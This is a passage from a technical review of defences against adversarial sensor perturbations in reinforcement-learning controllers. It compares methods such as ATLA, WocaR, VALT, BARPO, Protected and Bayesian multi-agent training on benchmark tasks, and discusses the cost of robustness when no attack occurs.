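| Method | Steps in millions | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty | 5–10 | 2839 | 1528 | 281 | 3196 |
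| PPO, WocaR | 2–10 | 1566 | 1575 | 3791 | −637 |
| PPO, ATLA | 10–20 | 3504 | 1806 | 2359 | 2408 |
| PPO, PA-ATLA | 10–20 | 3235 | 1020 | 1625 | 2700 |
| SAC, no defence | 0.5–3 | −51 | 2979 | 337 | −1953 |
| SAC, penalty | 0.5–3 | 2026 | 2947 | 5180 | 68 |
| SAC, alternation | 5.5–13 | 1823 | 3198 | 1343 | −354 |
| SAC, VALT with worst reading | 0.5–3 | 4647 | 3212 | 3442 | 1487 |
| SAC, VALT soft | 0.5–3 | 3584 | 2986 | 4981 | 2757 |

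With PPO, ATLA beat the penalty on three of four tasks but needed twice as many steps. With SAC, real alternation beat the penalty only on Hopper. VALT with the worst reading beat real alternation on every task, though only barely on Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the two learners are hard to keep balanced under real alternation, and that a softer adversary makes training steadier. Each score comes from 20 episodes per attack on a single controller, the median of several seeds, so small differences mean little.

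The choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the defence. On Hopper, undefended SAC scored 2,979 under its worst attack, far more than any PPO controller. If we compared a new defence built on SAC with an old one built on PPO, we would wrongly credit the new defence with SAC's advantage.

Reported results for the same method also vary widely. On HalfCheetah, WocaR's return was 4,148 against Belaire and colleagues' PA-AD adversaries, 1,566 in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, and −89 in Andam and colleagues'. Both the attackers and the implementations differed. Andam and colleagues report that WocaR's published code omits the original paper's weighting of important states. They excluded Belaire and colleagues' own method because it did not converge within 2 million steps.

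Co-training sometimes beats other defences against small sensor errors, but these results don't show that it does so in general, and it usually needs more samples. Its advantage is that it can be applied to attacks for which nobody has a suitable bound on the network's output, such as the large, slowly changing errors on the wind farm. These bounds widen as the permitted errors grow, and may become too loose to train with. Neither comparison tests large, slowly changing errors.

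*RobustRLlib* reports tests of 17 robust methods, including ATLA, in 273 settings with disturbed sensors, actions, physics and other conditions. On average, the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it worked best.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

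*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary policy-gradient training with training against the strongest adversary. The table gives nominal return, then the lowest return under six attacks. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of episodes that would have to be under the worst attack for the robust controller to have the higher average return.

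| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 44% |

If attacks are rare, the ordinary controller earns more reward on average. A designer may still prefer the robust one, because a single crash can do far more harm than the lost reward reflects.

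Li and colleagues argue that most of this loss is avoidable. They consider perturbation sets containing only readings that leave the best action unchanged, so one policy is optimal both with and without an adversary. Training fails to find this policy because the strongest adversary creates many points where the return is low but the gradient vanishes. In a small example with two states and two actions, measured from the worst possible return, the controller stuck at such a point gains less than half as much as one trained without an adversary.

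Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training, and they report that it consistently outperformed full-strength worst-case training. However, their assumption excludes cases such as the report game, in which the adversary hides information that matters and even perfect training lowers the nominal return. For a real robot, part of the lost return may come from poor training and part from the sensors.

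A designer can also set the acceptable loss of return directly. In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues adjust the weight of the robustness term during training to keep the estimated gap between nominal and worst-case return below a chosen share of the nominal return. A stricter limit did not always help. On HalfCheetah, a version based on RADIAL scored 4,680 under Robust SARSA attacks with a 20% limit but only 888 with a 10% limit.

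### Adapting after deployment

Another reply is to choose among several policies once the controller is in use, as Protected does. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) introduced this method, which keeps a policy only if no other policy in the set does at least as well under every attack. As Belaire and colleagues describe it, Protected draws a policy at random for each of 800 episodes, observes the return, and gives successful policies more weight.

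In the report game, the set would contain "trust" and "distrust". With an honest sensor, the adaptive controller would soon trust almost every report and earn close to 1, while the equilibrium controller would still earn 1/2. In the long run, this kind of learning does almost as well as the best single policy in the set. One of the two policies must earn at least 1/2 on average, so the adaptive controller would earn about 1/2 or more if the adversary can't foresee its random choices. But this guarantee covers only the long-run average, so if an adversary told the truth for 400 episodes and then lied, the controller might earn almost nothing until its weights changed.

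In Belaire and colleagues' tests, adaptation raised Protected's nominal return from 4,777 to 7,095 on HalfCheetah and from 5,019 to 6,319 on Walker2d. Both adapted returns were higher than ordinary PPO's. Without adaptation, Protected's return was below PPO's on HalfCheetah and about equal on Walker2d.

In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) train one policy that adapts within an episode. They study teams in which an adversary may take over one member. The other members don't know whether this has happened or what the adversary's objective is. A single worst-case policy can then do badly against a mild fault, because it is optimised for a much stronger opponent.

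They first measure how much each adversary harms a fixed reference team. If the team's return is 100 without an adversary and 0 against the worst one, an adversary that reduces it to 80 has a severity of 0.2. They divide severities into K equal classes, train the strongest adversary in each class, and train the team against all of them. The team learns to update its belief about the adversary's class from what it observes.

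Under full observation, Kazari and Dán prove that the worst-case policy for class k of K loses at most k/K of the range between the best and worst returns, compared with the best response to the actual adversary. With four classes and returns between 0 and 100, the policy for the mildest class loses at most 25, while the bound for a single worst-case policy is 100. The theorem assumes a policy designed for the right class, so the bound doesn't include any return lost while identifying that class.

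Kazari and Dán report that their method did better than existing ones against a wide variety of attacks on teams. A sensor adversary could be classified in the same way, by the harm it does to a reference controller. But their adversary keeps its type for the whole episode. A sensor adversary that sees the true state could send mild errors until the controller's belief has settled on mild errors, then send its most harmful reading.
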